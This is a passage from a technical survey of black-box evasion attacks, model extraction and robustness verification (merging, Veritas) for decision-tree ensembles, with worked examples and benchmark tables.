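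Around 30,000 queries per input is also a lot for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. Services can limit the number of requests, and a bank would probably investigate thousands of almost identical loan applications.

### Walking along the boundary

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use class labels to follow the boundary itself. The attack starts from any evading input and repeats three steps:

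- It uses a binary search between the evading input and x to find a point just on the evading side of the boundary.
- It queries random points around this one, adds up the directions that evade the model and subtracts those that don't. The result points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the evading region.
- It moves in this direction, halving the step until the new point evades the model, and then returns to the binary search.

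Moving away from the boundary helps because the next binary search approaches x from a different angle. For example, from (5, 5) the estimate points right, since every point whose a is slightly below 5 is in class −1. A step of 1 leads to (6, 5), and the line from there to x crosses the boundary at about (5, 4.33). The L2 distance to x falls from 2.83 to 2.40.

The convergence proof assumes that the score has a gradient and that this gradient is never zero at the boundary. Tree ensembles meet neither condition. The attack still runs because the boundary is made of flat pieces, and random queries can measure a piece's orientation. Chen and colleagues conclude that non-differentiability does not prevent their method from working.

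The larger problem is that the evading region can consist of separate pieces, like the two positive cells of the example. An attack that starts from the upper cell and takes short steps reaches the area around (5, 4) and stays there. A long step could jump over the strip, but the nearby class labels would not guide the attack in that direction. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a related problem, in which two good evasions lie on the same boundary but the path between them first leads away from x.

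### The gap to attacks that see the model

Zhang and colleagues ran both hard-label attacks on the same boosted trees as LT-Attack and the exact solver. The table gives average L∞ distances, ordered by the number of features.

| Dataset | Features | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | LT-Attack | Exact r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 8 | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| breast-cancer | 10 | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.235 | 0.222 |
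| HIGGS | 28 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| covtype | 54 | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| webspam | 254 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.195 | 0.117 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.028 | 0.013 |

With ten features or fewer, the hard-label attacks come within about 50% of the optimum. On MNIST, Sign-OPT's changes are about 14 times larger than necessary and HopSkipJump's about 8 times. The gap on MNIST is wider under L2, with averages of 1.20 and 1.45 against an optimum of 0.043. The number of features is a plausible cause of the gap, since random directions cover less of a larger space. However, the models with more features also differ in other ways, such as the number of trees, so the table is not proof of this.

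Some of the gap may arise because Zhang and colleagues started LT-Attack from 20 points and each hard-label attack from only one. This difference seems unlikely to explain a factor of eight or more.

On MNIST, Sign-OPT changes pixels by up to about 50 of the 255 steps between black and white, which a person could probably see. Hiding the model therefore makes it harder to attack without being noticed, although it doesn't make the model more robust. In fraud or spam detection, a noticeable change may be good enough for the attacker.

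The gap was much smaller on the MNIST model trained to resist attacks, where Sign-OPT averaged 0.513 and HopSkipJump 0.389 against an optimum of 0.270. HopSkipJump therefore understates the benefit of robust training even more than LT-Attack does, giving a 3.3-fold increase when the true increase is 19-fold.

### Finite differences on a step function

A score-based attacker has more information, but some score-based methods can't use it on trees. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, attack neural networks by estimating the gradient from scores. For each feature i they compute

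[f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ changes only feature i and h is 0.0001. On a neural network this usually gives a good approximation of the gradient with two queries per feature.

On a tree ensemble, the two scores are usually equal and the estimate is zero, as at (3, 3) in the example. At (4, 3), the two queries that vary a fall on opposite sides of a threshold and return −1 and −4. The estimate is then 3 / 0.0002 = 15,000, which depends mostly on the choice of h. A query distance of 1 would work better at the original input, because the scores at a = 4 and a = 2 are −1 and −4, which gives an estimate of 1.5 and correctly suggests raising a.

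*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. The attack, designed for images, changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the total change close to the maximum allowed. Like Cube, it tries large random jumps and uses the score to decide which to keep. Large jumps can cross thresholds far outside the range of a finite difference.

### A model that only looked robust

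The random forests and XGBoost models in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* show how much this difference matters for security classifiers. The study, from July 2026, covers four datasets:

- Phishing has 10,000 web addresses, with 48 features.
- UNSW-NB15 has 82,332 records of network traffic, with 43 features.
- NF-ToN-IoT contains traffic from connected devices. The study sampled 40,000 records, with 10 features.
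- HIKARI-2021 contains encrypted web traffic. The study sampled 20,000 records, with 83 features.

The attacks could change every feature by up to ε standard deviations, with ε between 0 and 0.3. The robustness index is the model's average accuracy over this range:

RI = (1/0.3) ∫₀^0.3 Acc(ε) dε.

If no attack affects a model, its index equals its ordinary accuracy. The study approximated the integral from ten values of ε, using 300 test inputs for ZOO and Square Attack and 120 for HopSkipJump.

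| Dataset | Model | Ordinary accuracy | RI, ZOO | RI, HopSkipJump | RI, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
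| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |

Under Square Attack, XGBoost's robustness index is below 0.5 on all four datasets, and the random forest is more robust on three of them. Under ZOO alone, XGBoost appears almost perfectly robust on three datasets and more robust than the random forest on all four. The gap between XGBoost's index under the two attacks was stable across five random seeds, averaging between 0.53 and 0.58 on each dataset, with standard deviations of at most 0.035.

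ZOO did not fail for lack of queries. For each value of ε, it made 20 queries per feature plus 20 more, or 980 on the phishing data, while Square Attack made 150. Increasing ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 left the index for XGBoost on phishing unchanged at 0.920. Estimating the gradient for all features instead of 12% of them also made no difference on phishing, but it lowered the index on UNSW-NB15 from 0.964 to 0.852.

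These tests varied the number of queries but not the distance h between them, which is what mattered in the example above. The study concludes that XGBoost's step-shaped surface inherently causes the failure. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that more queries don't help when they are all so close to the input that they rarely cross a threshold. A larger h might have made ZOO considerably stronger.

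ZOO may have had greater success on random forests because their steps are smaller and closer together. On phishing and UNSW-NB15, the forests had trees of depth up to 12, compared with 6 for XGBoost, so each tree could have up to 64 times as many leaves. This explanation is more likely than the study's, which attributes the difference to smoother boundaries, because a random forest is also a step function.

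The low scores under Square Attack also need some caution, because none of the attacks checks whether a real record could have the changed values. The study says the phishing features take two or three values. A yes-or-no feature coded as 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the attack can move it by at most 0.15. No web address produces a value of 0.15 for such a feature, and a system that rounded its inputs would undo the change. The index of 0.362 therefore shows that the model is brittle as a mathematical function, but a phisher might not be able to evade it this easily.

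### When an attack fails

Without Square Attack, an evaluator could have reported the XGBoost models as robust based on thousands of failed attempts. Those attempts would all have failed for the same reason, so their number adds almost no evidence. Using an attack that does not rely on gradients isn't enough to prevent this mistake either. On HIKARI-2021, HopSkipJump gave XGBoost an index of 0.894, while Square Attack lowered it to 0.438. Even the Square Attack figures are only upper bounds on robustness.

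An accuracy curve that stays flat as ε grows may mean that the attack never moves in a useful direction, though a very robust model could produce the same curve. ZOO's curve for XGBoost on HIKARI-2021 stayed at the model's ordinary accuracy over the whole range. To tell the two explanations apart, the evaluator can raise ε until evasion must be possible, for example until the attack could turn the input into a correctly classified example of another class. If the attack still fails, it is missing evasions that exist.

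Evaluators usually have the model itself, so they aren't limited to queries. For a tree ensemble, they can run LT-Attack, an exact solver or a verifier. Query attacks are more useful for estimating what an outsider could do with a given number of attempts.

### Attacking a substitute

An attacker can train a substitute model instead of searching on the target. They query the target, train the substitute on its answers, attack the substitute with white-box methods, and submit the resulting input to the target. The attack transfers if the target also misclassifies that input. Most of the queries can be ordinary-looking inputs, which makes the attack harder to notice than a long search around a single input.

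The smallest evasions of tree ensembles transfer poorly because they lie exactly on a threshold. Suppose the substitute matches the three example trees except that its threshold in tree 1 is 4.8 instead of 5. The substitute's nearest evasion is (4.8, 3), which the target still assigns to class −1. An attacker who moves on to (5.5, 3) succeeds despite the error. Transferred attacks therefore need a safety margin and are usually larger than necessary. A larger margin is not always safer, though, because raising b above 3 by a similar margin would put the input in the negative strip.

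*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) tested transfer between five kinds of model trained on handwritten digits: a neural network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a single decision tree. The tree was the most vulnerable target, and most of the adversarial examples made for the other models also fooled it. Examples made for the tree hardly ever fooled the neural network, probably because an attack on a single tree only has to change the few pixels tested on the way to another leaf, which may barely change the output of a network that combines all the pixels. The experiment is mainly of historical interest for tree ensembles, since hundreds of trees depend on many more pixels than one tree.

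Fuyong Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-based evasion attacks on tree ensemble classifiers*, developed a substitute attack specifically for ensembles. They consider trees whose inputs and outputs are all binary. OPT and HopSkipJump are of little use here because a binary search has no intermediate values to test. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the attack gives each feature a weight and uses the weights to look for an evasion that changes few features. An attacker who can't see the ensemble computes the weights on a substitute. For attackers who can see it, the paper also gives an exact integer program that is about four times faster than the MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues.

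### Extracting the tree

A substitute model only approximates the target, but an attacker can sometimes recover a decision tree exactly. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) shows how to do this when a prediction service returns a confidence value along with the class. If every leaf has a different confidence value, the value returned for a query identifies the leaf that the input reached.

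Suppose the target is tree 3 of the example by itself. A query at (3, 3) returns −1, and so do queries with b at its lowest and highest possible values. A leaf box has no gaps, so if both ends of a line reach the same leaf, every point between them does too, which means b doesn't matter in this leaf. Raising a to 10 returns +2, and a binary search finds that the output changes at a = 4. Searching the range from 0 to 10 to a precision of 0.001 takes about 14 queries. The same procedure in the new leaf finds the threshold at b = 3.5 and the −2 leaf beyond it, and the attacker has then recovered the whole tree.

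Extracting the whole tree takes a fixed number of queries, after which the attacker can compute the smallest evasion for any input in linear time without further queries. OPT starts again for every input, so at 30,000 queries each, a hundred inputs would take three million.

Ensembles are harder to extract because the score is a sum and does not identify the leaves. In the three-tree example, the scores −1 and −2 each occur in two different regions, so equal scores at two points don't prove that nothing changes between them. Some thresholds also can't be detected from where the attacker starts. Varying b at a = 3 reveals only the threshold at b = 4, because the one at b = 3.5 affects the score only when a is at least 4. The attacker therefore has to repeat the search in many regions, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

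A service can make extraction harder by returning only the class, since neighbouring leaves with the same class then look identical. This does less to prevent evasion, because the attacker doesn't need to distinguish leaves that lead to the same decision and can still locate the boundaries between approval and rejection by binary search on the class alone.

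## Proving robustness by merging trees

The MILP can prove that no evasion exists within a given distance, but on the largest models it takes about an hour per input. Chen and colleagues developed a faster but usually less precise method. It computes an upper limit on the score an attacker could reach, then lowers that limit by looking at small groups of trees together. If the limit falls to zero or below, the input is safe at that distance.

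### The graph of overlapping leaves

Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most ε, which is an L∞ budget. The method discards every leaf whose box the attacker cannot reach. Each remaining leaf becomes a node in a graph, and an edge joins two nodes if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so every edge joins leaves from different trees.

For the input (3, 3) in the three-tree example and ε = 1, six leaves remain:

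| Tree | Reachable leaves and their values |
|---|---|
| 1 | a < 5 (−2) |
| 2 | b < 4 (−1); b ≥ 4 (+2) |
| 3 | a < 4 (−1); a ≥ 4 and b < 3.5 (+2); a ≥ 4 and b ≥ 3.5 (−2) |

The graph has ten edges. An edge joins every pair of leaves from different trees except the +2 leaves of trees 2 and 3, because b can't be both at least 4 and below 3.5.

A clique is a set of nodes in which every two share an edge. With K trees, each clique of K nodes contains one leaf from each tree. These cliques are exactly the leaf tuples that some input within distance ε reaches, because a tuple is valid exactly when every two of its boxes overlap.

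Under L∞, the region within distance ε of x is a box, and every leaf box in the graph overlaps it. The rule that pairwise overlapping boxes share a point therefore applies to a clique's leaf boxes together with this region, so the leaf boxes have a common point within the attacker's reach.

In the example, the graph has five cliques of three nodes, with sums of −4, −1, −1, −5 and −2. The highest is −1, so no evasion exists within distance 1.

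The boxicity of a graph is the smallest number of dimensions in which its nodes can be represented as boxes that overlap exactly when the nodes are connected. Here it is at most the number of features, so exact verification takes polynomial time when that number is fixed. Boxes also make it easier to search for cliques, because the overlap of several leaf boxes is again a box. The algorithm can therefore replace a clique with a single node that has that box and the sum of the leaf values. To add a leaf from another tree, it compares two boxes instead of checking the new leaf against every member of the clique.

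### From a rough bound to an exact one

Listing every clique takes too long for a large ensemble, but the verifier only needs an upper bound on the highest sum, v*. The simplest bound ignores the edges and adds up the best reachable leaf of every tree:

Σₖ max over i in Vₖ of vᵢ ≥ v*,

where Vₖ is the set of reachable leaves of tree k and vᵢ is the value of leaf i. Ignoring the edges allows impossible combinations, which can raise the bound but never lower it below v*.

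In the example, when ε is below 1, the only reachable leaves are the ones x reaches, and the bound is −4. At ε = 1 the bound rises to −2 + 2 + 2 = +2, so this first-level bound certifies only radii below 1, half the true r* of 2. The bound reaches +2 because it includes the one pair of leaves that no single input can reach together.

Merging removes such pairs. The algorithm divides the trees into groups of T and lists the cliques within each group. Each clique becomes a node, and each group then counts as one tree. Adding up the best node of every group gives a bound that is at least as tight as before. It can then merge the groups in the same way, level by level, until one group contains all the trees and the bound equals v*.

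Merging trees 2 and 3 at ε = 1 gives these sums:

| | a < 4 | a ≥ 4, b < 3.5 | a ≥ 4, b ≥ 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b < 4** | −2 | +1 | −3 |
| **b ≥ 4** | +1 | no overlap | 0 |

The best valid pair sums to +1 instead of +4. Adding −2 from tree 1 gives a bound of −1, which certifies the input. No other leaf becomes reachable until ε = 2, so the same calculation certifies every radius below 2. At ε = 2, the +1 leaf of tree 1 becomes reachable and the bound rises to +2, the score of the real evasion (5, 3), so a single merge is enough to find r* = 2 exactly.

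Merging trees 1 and 2 instead would not help. They test different features, so every leaf of one overlaps every leaf of the other, and the best pair still consists of the two best leaves. Trees 1 and 3 both test a, but merging them doesn't help either, because their best leaves overlap. The published algorithm groups trees in the order they come, without checking which ones conflict. With groups of two, it would merge trees 1 and 2 first and certify ε = 1 only at the second level, once all three trees were merged.

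A cheaper way to use some of the edges is to check only those between consecutive trees. The algorithm goes through the trees in order and computes for each leaf the highest sum of any path that ends there:

dᵢ = vᵢ + max over j of dⱼ,

where j runs over the leaves of the previous tree that overlap leaf i. The highest d in the last tree is an upper bound on v*, because every clique is also a path. In the order 1, 2, 3, this path bound is −1 at ε = 1, so it certifies the input without any merging. In the order 2, 1, 3, it is +2, because trees 2 and 3 are no longer neighbours and the algorithm misses their conflict.

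### Searching over the radius

Each run tests one radius ε, so Chen and colleagues use a ten-step binary search to find the largest one they can certify. Increasing ε can only add leaves, so it never lowers the bound.

Suppose the search for (3, 3) starts with a range of 0 to 4 and merges trees 2 and 3. It fails at 2, succeeds at 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and continues toward 2 from below. After ten steps, the remaining range is 4/1,024 wide, or about 0.004. With the first-level bound alone, the same search would approach 1.

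The bound can be positive even when no evasion exists, because the leaves that produce it may be incompatible. The search treats any radius with a positive bound as uncertified and tries a smaller one, so its result is always a valid lower bound on r*. Devos and colleagues point out that merging yields an evading input only if it runs until all the trees are in one group.

The allowed region can be any box, not just a cube around x, so the method can also test what happens when some features stay fixed. In the example, with a fixed at 3 and b free to take any value, the reachable leaves are worth at most −2, +2 and −1. These sum to −1, so no change to b alone can flip the prediction. Chen and colleagues used the same idea to test digit images one pixel at a time. Many pixels could take any value without affecting the prediction, but for some pixels the ordinary model was certified only against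 very small changes. The model trained for robustness was less sensitive to single pixels.

### More than two classes

A boosted model for ten digits has a separate set of trees for each digit and predicts the digit with the highest score. To test whether the model could mistake a 7 for a 1, Chen and colleagues combine the trees for both digits and reverse the signs of the leaf values in the trees for 7. The sum is the score for 1 minus the score for 7, and the verifier checks whether it can become positive. They repeat this for the other eight digits and keep the smallest of the nine radii.

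This is enough to show that the prediction stays a 7, because any misclassification requires some other digit to beat 7. It doesn't show whether an attacker can obtain a particular wrong class, because the target must then beat every other class on the same input. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, give an example of a three-class forest where class 0 beats class 1 on some inputs and class 2 on others, but never both on the same input. On six real datasets, pairwise comparisons left between 7% and 30% of such targeted questions unresolved for boosted trees, and between 9% and 27% for random forests. Devos et al. call these results incorrect, but a radius certified by pairwise comparison is still safe for a targeted attack, though it may be smaller than necessary.

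### How close the bounds come to r*

Chen and colleagues tested the method on ordinary boosted trees, using the simple sum after merging. Devos and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a newer version of the Gurobi solver. They trained their own models with the same tree counts and depths but retuned the learning rate. The table gives the average certified radius as a share of r* and the speedup over the MILP.

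| Dataset | Share of r*, Chen | Time per input, Chen | Speedup, Chen | Share of r*, Devos | Speedup, Devos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00 | 5.1 s | 71 times | 0.84 | 7 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.86 | 11.8 s | 97 times | 0.87 | 337 times |
| Digits, 2 vs. 6 | 0.81 | 0.6 s | 39 times | 0.92 | 9 times |
| covtype | 0.79 | 3.4 s | 105 times | 0.57 | 13 times |
| HIGGS | 0.79 | 1.3 s | 3,163 times | 0.46 | 922 times |
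| webspam | 0.66 | 0.4 s | 117 times | 0.69 | 31 times |

Merging gives far better bounds than the MILP's linear relaxation. On HIGGS, merging certified a bound of 0.0022 in just over a second, while the relaxation took 50 minutes to certify 0.00035.

The 1.00 for MNIST is only approximate. Both averages are rounded to 0.011, so the true ratio could be several percent lower, and the MILP average covers only 50 images, compared with 500 for merging. The later figure of 0.84 is a better guide to what an evaluator should expect on a similar model. The figure for HIGGS fell further, from 0.79 to 0.46, so the quality of the bound seems to depend heavily on the model.

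The path bound improves some of these results but takes longer. On HIGGS, it raised the share from 0.79 to 0.82 and the time from 1.3 to 22 seconds. It was a better choice on the MNIST model trained for robustness, where it certified an average of 0.264 in 7.7 seconds after one level of merging, compared with 0.253 in 12.6 seconds for the simple sum after two levels. The true average was also 0.264.

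Chen and colleagues note that merging can in principle be stopped at any time, since every level gives a valid bound. On a 20-tree model, their bounds converged to the exact value as they added levels. But there are few levels, and the time and memory needed grow very quickly with each one. If every tree has ten reachable leaves, a group of two trees can have 100 nodes, a group of four 10,000, and a group of eight 100 million. Overlap checks remove many of these nodes, but often not enough. Devos and colleagues ran the method on ten covtype inputs, merging groups in pairs. Two levels took 0.43 seconds per input on average, and three levels took 11 seconds. At four levels, the program ran out of its 8 GiB of memory. An evaluator with five seconds per input would have to use the two-level bound.

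Stopping the MILP early is even less useful. Its lower bound usually stays loose until just before the solver finds the optimum. In the same experiments, the MILP ran for 114 hours in total. Stopping each run once its two bounds were within 20% of each other would have saved only 12 minutes.

### Verified accuracy

An evaluator interested in only one budget can skip the binary search and test each input once at that radius. Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the verifier certifies, and it is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

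Chen and colleagues report a verified accuracy of 78% on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.2, which lets the attacker change every pixel by up to a fifth of the range from black to white. The model had 200 trees per digit and had been trained to resist changes of up to 0.3. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 98.0%. Verification took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for the MILP.

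The remaining 20 percentage points are images that the model classifies correctly but the verifier could not certify. Some may be safe, but the certified radius on this model averaged 96% of r*, so loose bounds probably explain only a small part of the gap. The ordinary MNIST model has an average r* of 0.011, so it would have almost no robust accuracy at this budget.

### Extending the method to L1 and L2

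The method relies on the attacker's region being a box, which is true only under L∞. In two dimensions, an L1 region is a diamond and an L2 region is a disc. A diamond can overlap each of two boxes, and the boxes can overlap each other, without all three having a common point.

Suppose the example had only trees 1 and 2, and the attacker started at (3, 3) with an L1 budget of 2.5. The positive leaf of tree 1 requires a ≥ 5, which is 2 away, and the positive leaf of tree 2 requires b ≥ 4, which is 1 away. Both leaves are within reach and their boxes overlap, so the original method would count them as a valid pair with a sum of +3. But the nearest point in both boxes is (5, 4), at an L1 distance of 3, which exceeds the budget.

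To fix this, Wang and colleagues compute the distance from x to each clique's box after forming the cliques in a group, and discard the cliques whose boxes lie beyond the budget. This check takes time proportional to the number of features. In the two-tree example, it removes the +3 pair. The best remaining sum is 0, which still counts as class −1, so the input is safe at 2.5. Merging these two trees did not help under L∞, but it helps here because the two changes share the same budget.

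They compared the extended method with the exact MILP on five datasets, using ensembles of 20 trees trained for L∞ robustness. They measured verified error, the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies or the verifier can't certify. Under L1, merging gave the same verified error as the MILP on four datasets. On the fifth, the digits 2 and 6, merging gave 8.8% and the MILP gave 8.6%. Merging was two to eight times faster.

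These are easy cases. The MILP needed less than a tenth of a second per input, and two levels of merging in threes leave only three groups of trees. The L1 budgets were also at most 0.3, and an L1 region lies inside the L∞ region of the same radius, so the original method could have certified many of these inputs without the extension.

Larger ensembles are likely to give looser bounds under L1 and L2, because the method adds up each group's worst case as if that group had the whole budget to itself. With a hundred groups, this can allow the attacker up to a hundred times the actual budget. Wang and colleagues did not test the extension on ensembles that large, and for L2 they report verified errors but no exact values to compare them with.

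Their other experiments show why separate certificates for L1 and L2 are useful. They trained ensembles to tell the digits 1 and 5 apart, with five trees for the L1 tests and three for the L2 tests, and gave the attacker a budget of 0.8 in the norm being tested.

| Training | Ordinary error, L1 test | Verified error, L1 | Ordinary error, L2 test | Verified error, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6% | 97.4% | 2.4% | 100% |
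| For L∞ changes of 0.3 | 0.6% | 64.1% | 2.1% | 97.7% |
| For the tested norm | 4.6% | 36.2% | 23.3% | 50.5% |

Training against L∞ changes gave almost no protection under L2. An L2 budget of 0.8 lets the attacker change a single pixel by 0.8, while the L∞ training only covered changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Ensembles of three trees are small enough to merge completely, so the high verified errors probably reflect weak models rather than loose bounds. Training for L2 halved the verified error but raised the ordinary error to 23.3%. Part of that increase may be because Wang and colleagues used only 1,000 images for L2 training to save time.

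## Best-first search with bounds from both sides

Merging tightens its bound in a few large steps, each requiring far more computation than the last, and it yields an evading input only if it runs to the end. Devos and colleagues designed Veritas ("verification of trees using anytime search") to take many small steps and produce evading inputs along the way. Like merging, Veritas looks for the highest score an attacker can reach within a given L∞ distance, but it builds leaf tuples one tree at a time, always extending the most promising tuple.

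### Ranking partial tuples

A partial tuple s has one leaf from each of the first few trees. Its box is the part of the attacker's region where all the chosen leaf boxes overlap. Veritas ranks partial tuples by

f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

where g(s) is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far. For each remaining tree, h(s) adds the highest value of any leaf that overlaps the box of s.

The search starts with a list that holds only the empty tuple. At each step it removes the tuple with the highest f, extends it with every compatible leaf of the next tree, and adds the resulting tuples to the list. This is the A* algorithm for finding shortest paths, adapted to find the highest score instead.

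The estimate f(s) is never too low, because any leaf that later completes s must overlap the box of s and is therefore among the leaves over which h takes its maximum. The estimate can be too high, because h does not account for whether the remaining leaves overlap each other. The best leaves of two trees may each overlap the box of s but not one another. As the search adds leaves, the box shrinks and fewer leaves overlap it, so f can only fall or stay the same.

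The first complete tuple to reach the top of the list is therefore optimal. It has no remaining trees, so its f is its actual score, and no other tuple on the list can lead to a higher score. If the search stops earlier, the highest f on the list is still an upper bound on the maximum score, because every valid tuple not yet built extends one on the list.

For the input (3, 3) in the three-tree example, the search at radius 1 takes two steps:

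| Leaves chosen | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −2 + 2 + 2 | +2 |
| tree 1: −2 | −2 | 2 + 2 | +2 |
| tree 1: −2, tree 2: −1 (b < 4) | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| tree 1: −2, tree 2: +2 (b ≥ 4) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The bound starts at +2, the same as the first-level bound in merging. Only one leaf of tree 1 is within reach, so choosing it doesn't change the bound. In tree 2, the +2 leaf requires b ≥ 4, which rules out the +2 leaf of tree 3, and the −1 leaf adds too little. Both options have an f of −1, so the bound falls to −1, which certifies the input before the search has chosen a leaf in tree 3. Merging trees 1 and 2 left the bound at +2 because merging checks for conflicts only within a group, while Veritas checks each choice against all the remaining trees.

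At radius 2, the +1 leaf of tree 1 becomes reachable and the bound starts at +5. The search chooses that leaf first, and the bound drops to +2 after the search extends the tuple with tree 2's leaves. The search then completes the tuple +1, −1, +2, whose score is +2. No entry on the list has a higher f, so +2 is the highest score within the radius, and the nearest point in the tuple's box is the evasion (5, 3).

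### Finding evading inputs early

In a large ensemble, the ordinary search can spend most of its time on short tuples. They have many remaining trees, so h adds up many optimistic guesses, and a short tuple often looks better than a nearly complete one. To reach complete tuples sooner, Veritas can give h less weight:

f(s) = g(s) + w·h(s), with 0 < w ≤ 1.

With w = 0.4 at radius 2, the first complete tuple in the example is +1, +2, −2. Its score of +1 is positive, so the point (5, 4) evades the model, although a higher score is possible. The lower weight saves no steps in an example this small.

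Each complete tuple gives a lower bound on the highest score. Veritas raises w whenever it finds one and continues from the same list, so the solutions tend to improve. Devos and colleagues also state that the highest score is at most the score found divided by w. This bound can fail when leaf values are negative. If the search found a score of −1 with w = 0.5, the formula would give an upper bound of −2, below a score already reached. Adding a constant to each tree can make all the leaf values non-negative, and the constants can be subtracted from the total afterward, but the guarantee then applies to the shifted scores and is much weaker. This matters little in practice because Devos and colleagues prefer the upper bounds from the unweighted search, which usually converge faster.

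All these bounds concern the model's score at one radius. They translate into bounds on distance as follows, for an input in class −1:

| Result at a given radius | What it says about r* |
|---|---|
| The upper bound on the score is 0 or less | No evasion lies within the radius, so r* is at least that large |
| A complete tuple has a positive score | An evasion lies within the radius, so r* is at most that large |
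| Neither | Undecided |

An upper bound on the score gives a lower bound on the distance, and vice versa. A binary search over the radius can use both bounds.

### Tests against merging and the exact solver

In an early version of their paper, Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with merging on handwritten digits, using a boosted model with 50 trees of depth 5. They picked a digit and a wrong label at random, then searched for the smallest change that makes the wrong label outscore the right one. They ran 1,260 of these searches, each with ten radii and up to ten seconds per radius.

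Veritas proved its distance optimal in 99% of the searches. Pixel values are whole numbers, so a proof only requires the upper and lower bounds on the distance to leave a single whole number between them. Veritas's bound on the score was tighter than merging's in all 12,600 calculations, but it improved the lower bound on the distance in only 15.5% of the searches. In the others, the two methods certified the same distance because the binary search depends only on whether the score bound is positive.

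The speed comparison used the time Veritas took to match the best bound that merging reached. Veritas was faster in 98% of the calculations, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%. This measure can overstate Veritas's advantage, because merging ran until it finished or ran out of time or memory, and its last level may take very long for a small improvement.

The published version makes a more demanding comparison, using larger models and the exact MILP as a reference. The table shows the average certified distance as a share of r* and the average time per input.

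| Dataset | Share of r*, Veritas | Share of r*, merging | Time, Veritas | Time, merging | Time, MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijcnn1 | 99.5% | 90% | 0.33 s | 2.8 s | 9.3 s |
| covtype | 99.2% | 57% | 0.5 s | 2.9 s | 37 s |
| Digits, 2 vs. 6 | 95% | 92% | 1.6 s | 0.07 s | 0.66 s |
| webspam | 95% | 69% | 1.3 s | 1.2 s | 36 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91% | 87% | 6.5 s | 0.25 s | 85 s |
| HIGGS | 88% | 46% | 1.5 s | 2.9 s | 44 min |
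| MNIST | 85.5% | 83.5% | 2.2 s | 4.3 s | 30 s |

Veritas gave the best lower bound on every dataset, but merging was faster on three of the seven. Merging's first level removes many conflicts without computing any estimates, so merging is often the better choice when a rough bound in a fraction of a second is enough. On the 1,000-tree model for the digits 2 and 6, Veritas was even slower than the exact MILP solver. Devos and colleagues could not explain why the solver does so well on that model.

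Veritas is also more predictable. On covtype, the standard deviation of run times was 32 seconds for merging, around an average of 2.9 seconds, and 0.07 seconds for Veritas. Veritas never used more than 150 MiB of memory, while merging often failed with 4 GiB. Both methods take time exponential in the number of trees in the worst case, but merging has to list all the small cliques before it can build larger ones, while Veritas builds only cliques that could still beat the best score.

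### Where the search slows down

Robustness questions are relatively easy because the attacker's small region puts most leaves out of reach. To test harder problems, Devos and colleagues searched for the highest output of an ensemble under random limits on the features. They generated 2,160 problems for each of four datasets, using ensembles of 25 to 500 trees of depth 3 to 8. The limits left as few as 10% of the leaves reachable in the easiest problems and nearly all in the hardest. Each search could run for up to 30 seconds.

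Veritas found exact solutions to three to five times as many problems as merging did. On three datasets, the gap between its two bounds was at most half the upper bound in more than 95% of cases. On HIGGS, that share fell to 69%. For merging, it was between 3% and 11%. The gap grew with both the number and the depth of the trees. With few limits on the input, most leaves of the remaining trees are compatible with any short tuple, so h stays high and does little to distinguish one tuple from another.

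Questions about pairs of inputs are harder still. In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked whether any two inputs in the input space can differ in only one chosen feature yet get different classes. Neither input is fixed, so the search isn't limited to a small region. When they adapted the multi-class version of Veritas to this task, it timed out on all but two problems, while their improved MILP solved every multi-class problem in the test.

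Some constraints on the input help the search and make its results more realistic. Veritas can discard a partial tuple as soon as no input in its box meets a given constraint. Devos and colleagues used this on a football model whose input encodes the type of each action (pass, shot and so on) as yes-or-no features, exactly one of which must be "yes". In a related model of scoring chances, the search found oddly high ratings for some shots from outside the penalty area, near the corner flag. The training data had only 11 shots from there, 8 of them goals, probably because the labellers recorded such a kick as a shot only if it went in or forced a save.

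### All classes at once

Comparing classes in pairs can't always settle whether an attacker can obtain a particular wrong class, the target. The multi-class version of Veritas by Devos and colleagues instead maximises the target's lead over its strongest rival:

lead(x) = F_t(x) − max over c ≠ t of F_c(x),

where F_c(x) is the score of class c and t is the target. If the highest possible lead is positive, a targeted attack exists.

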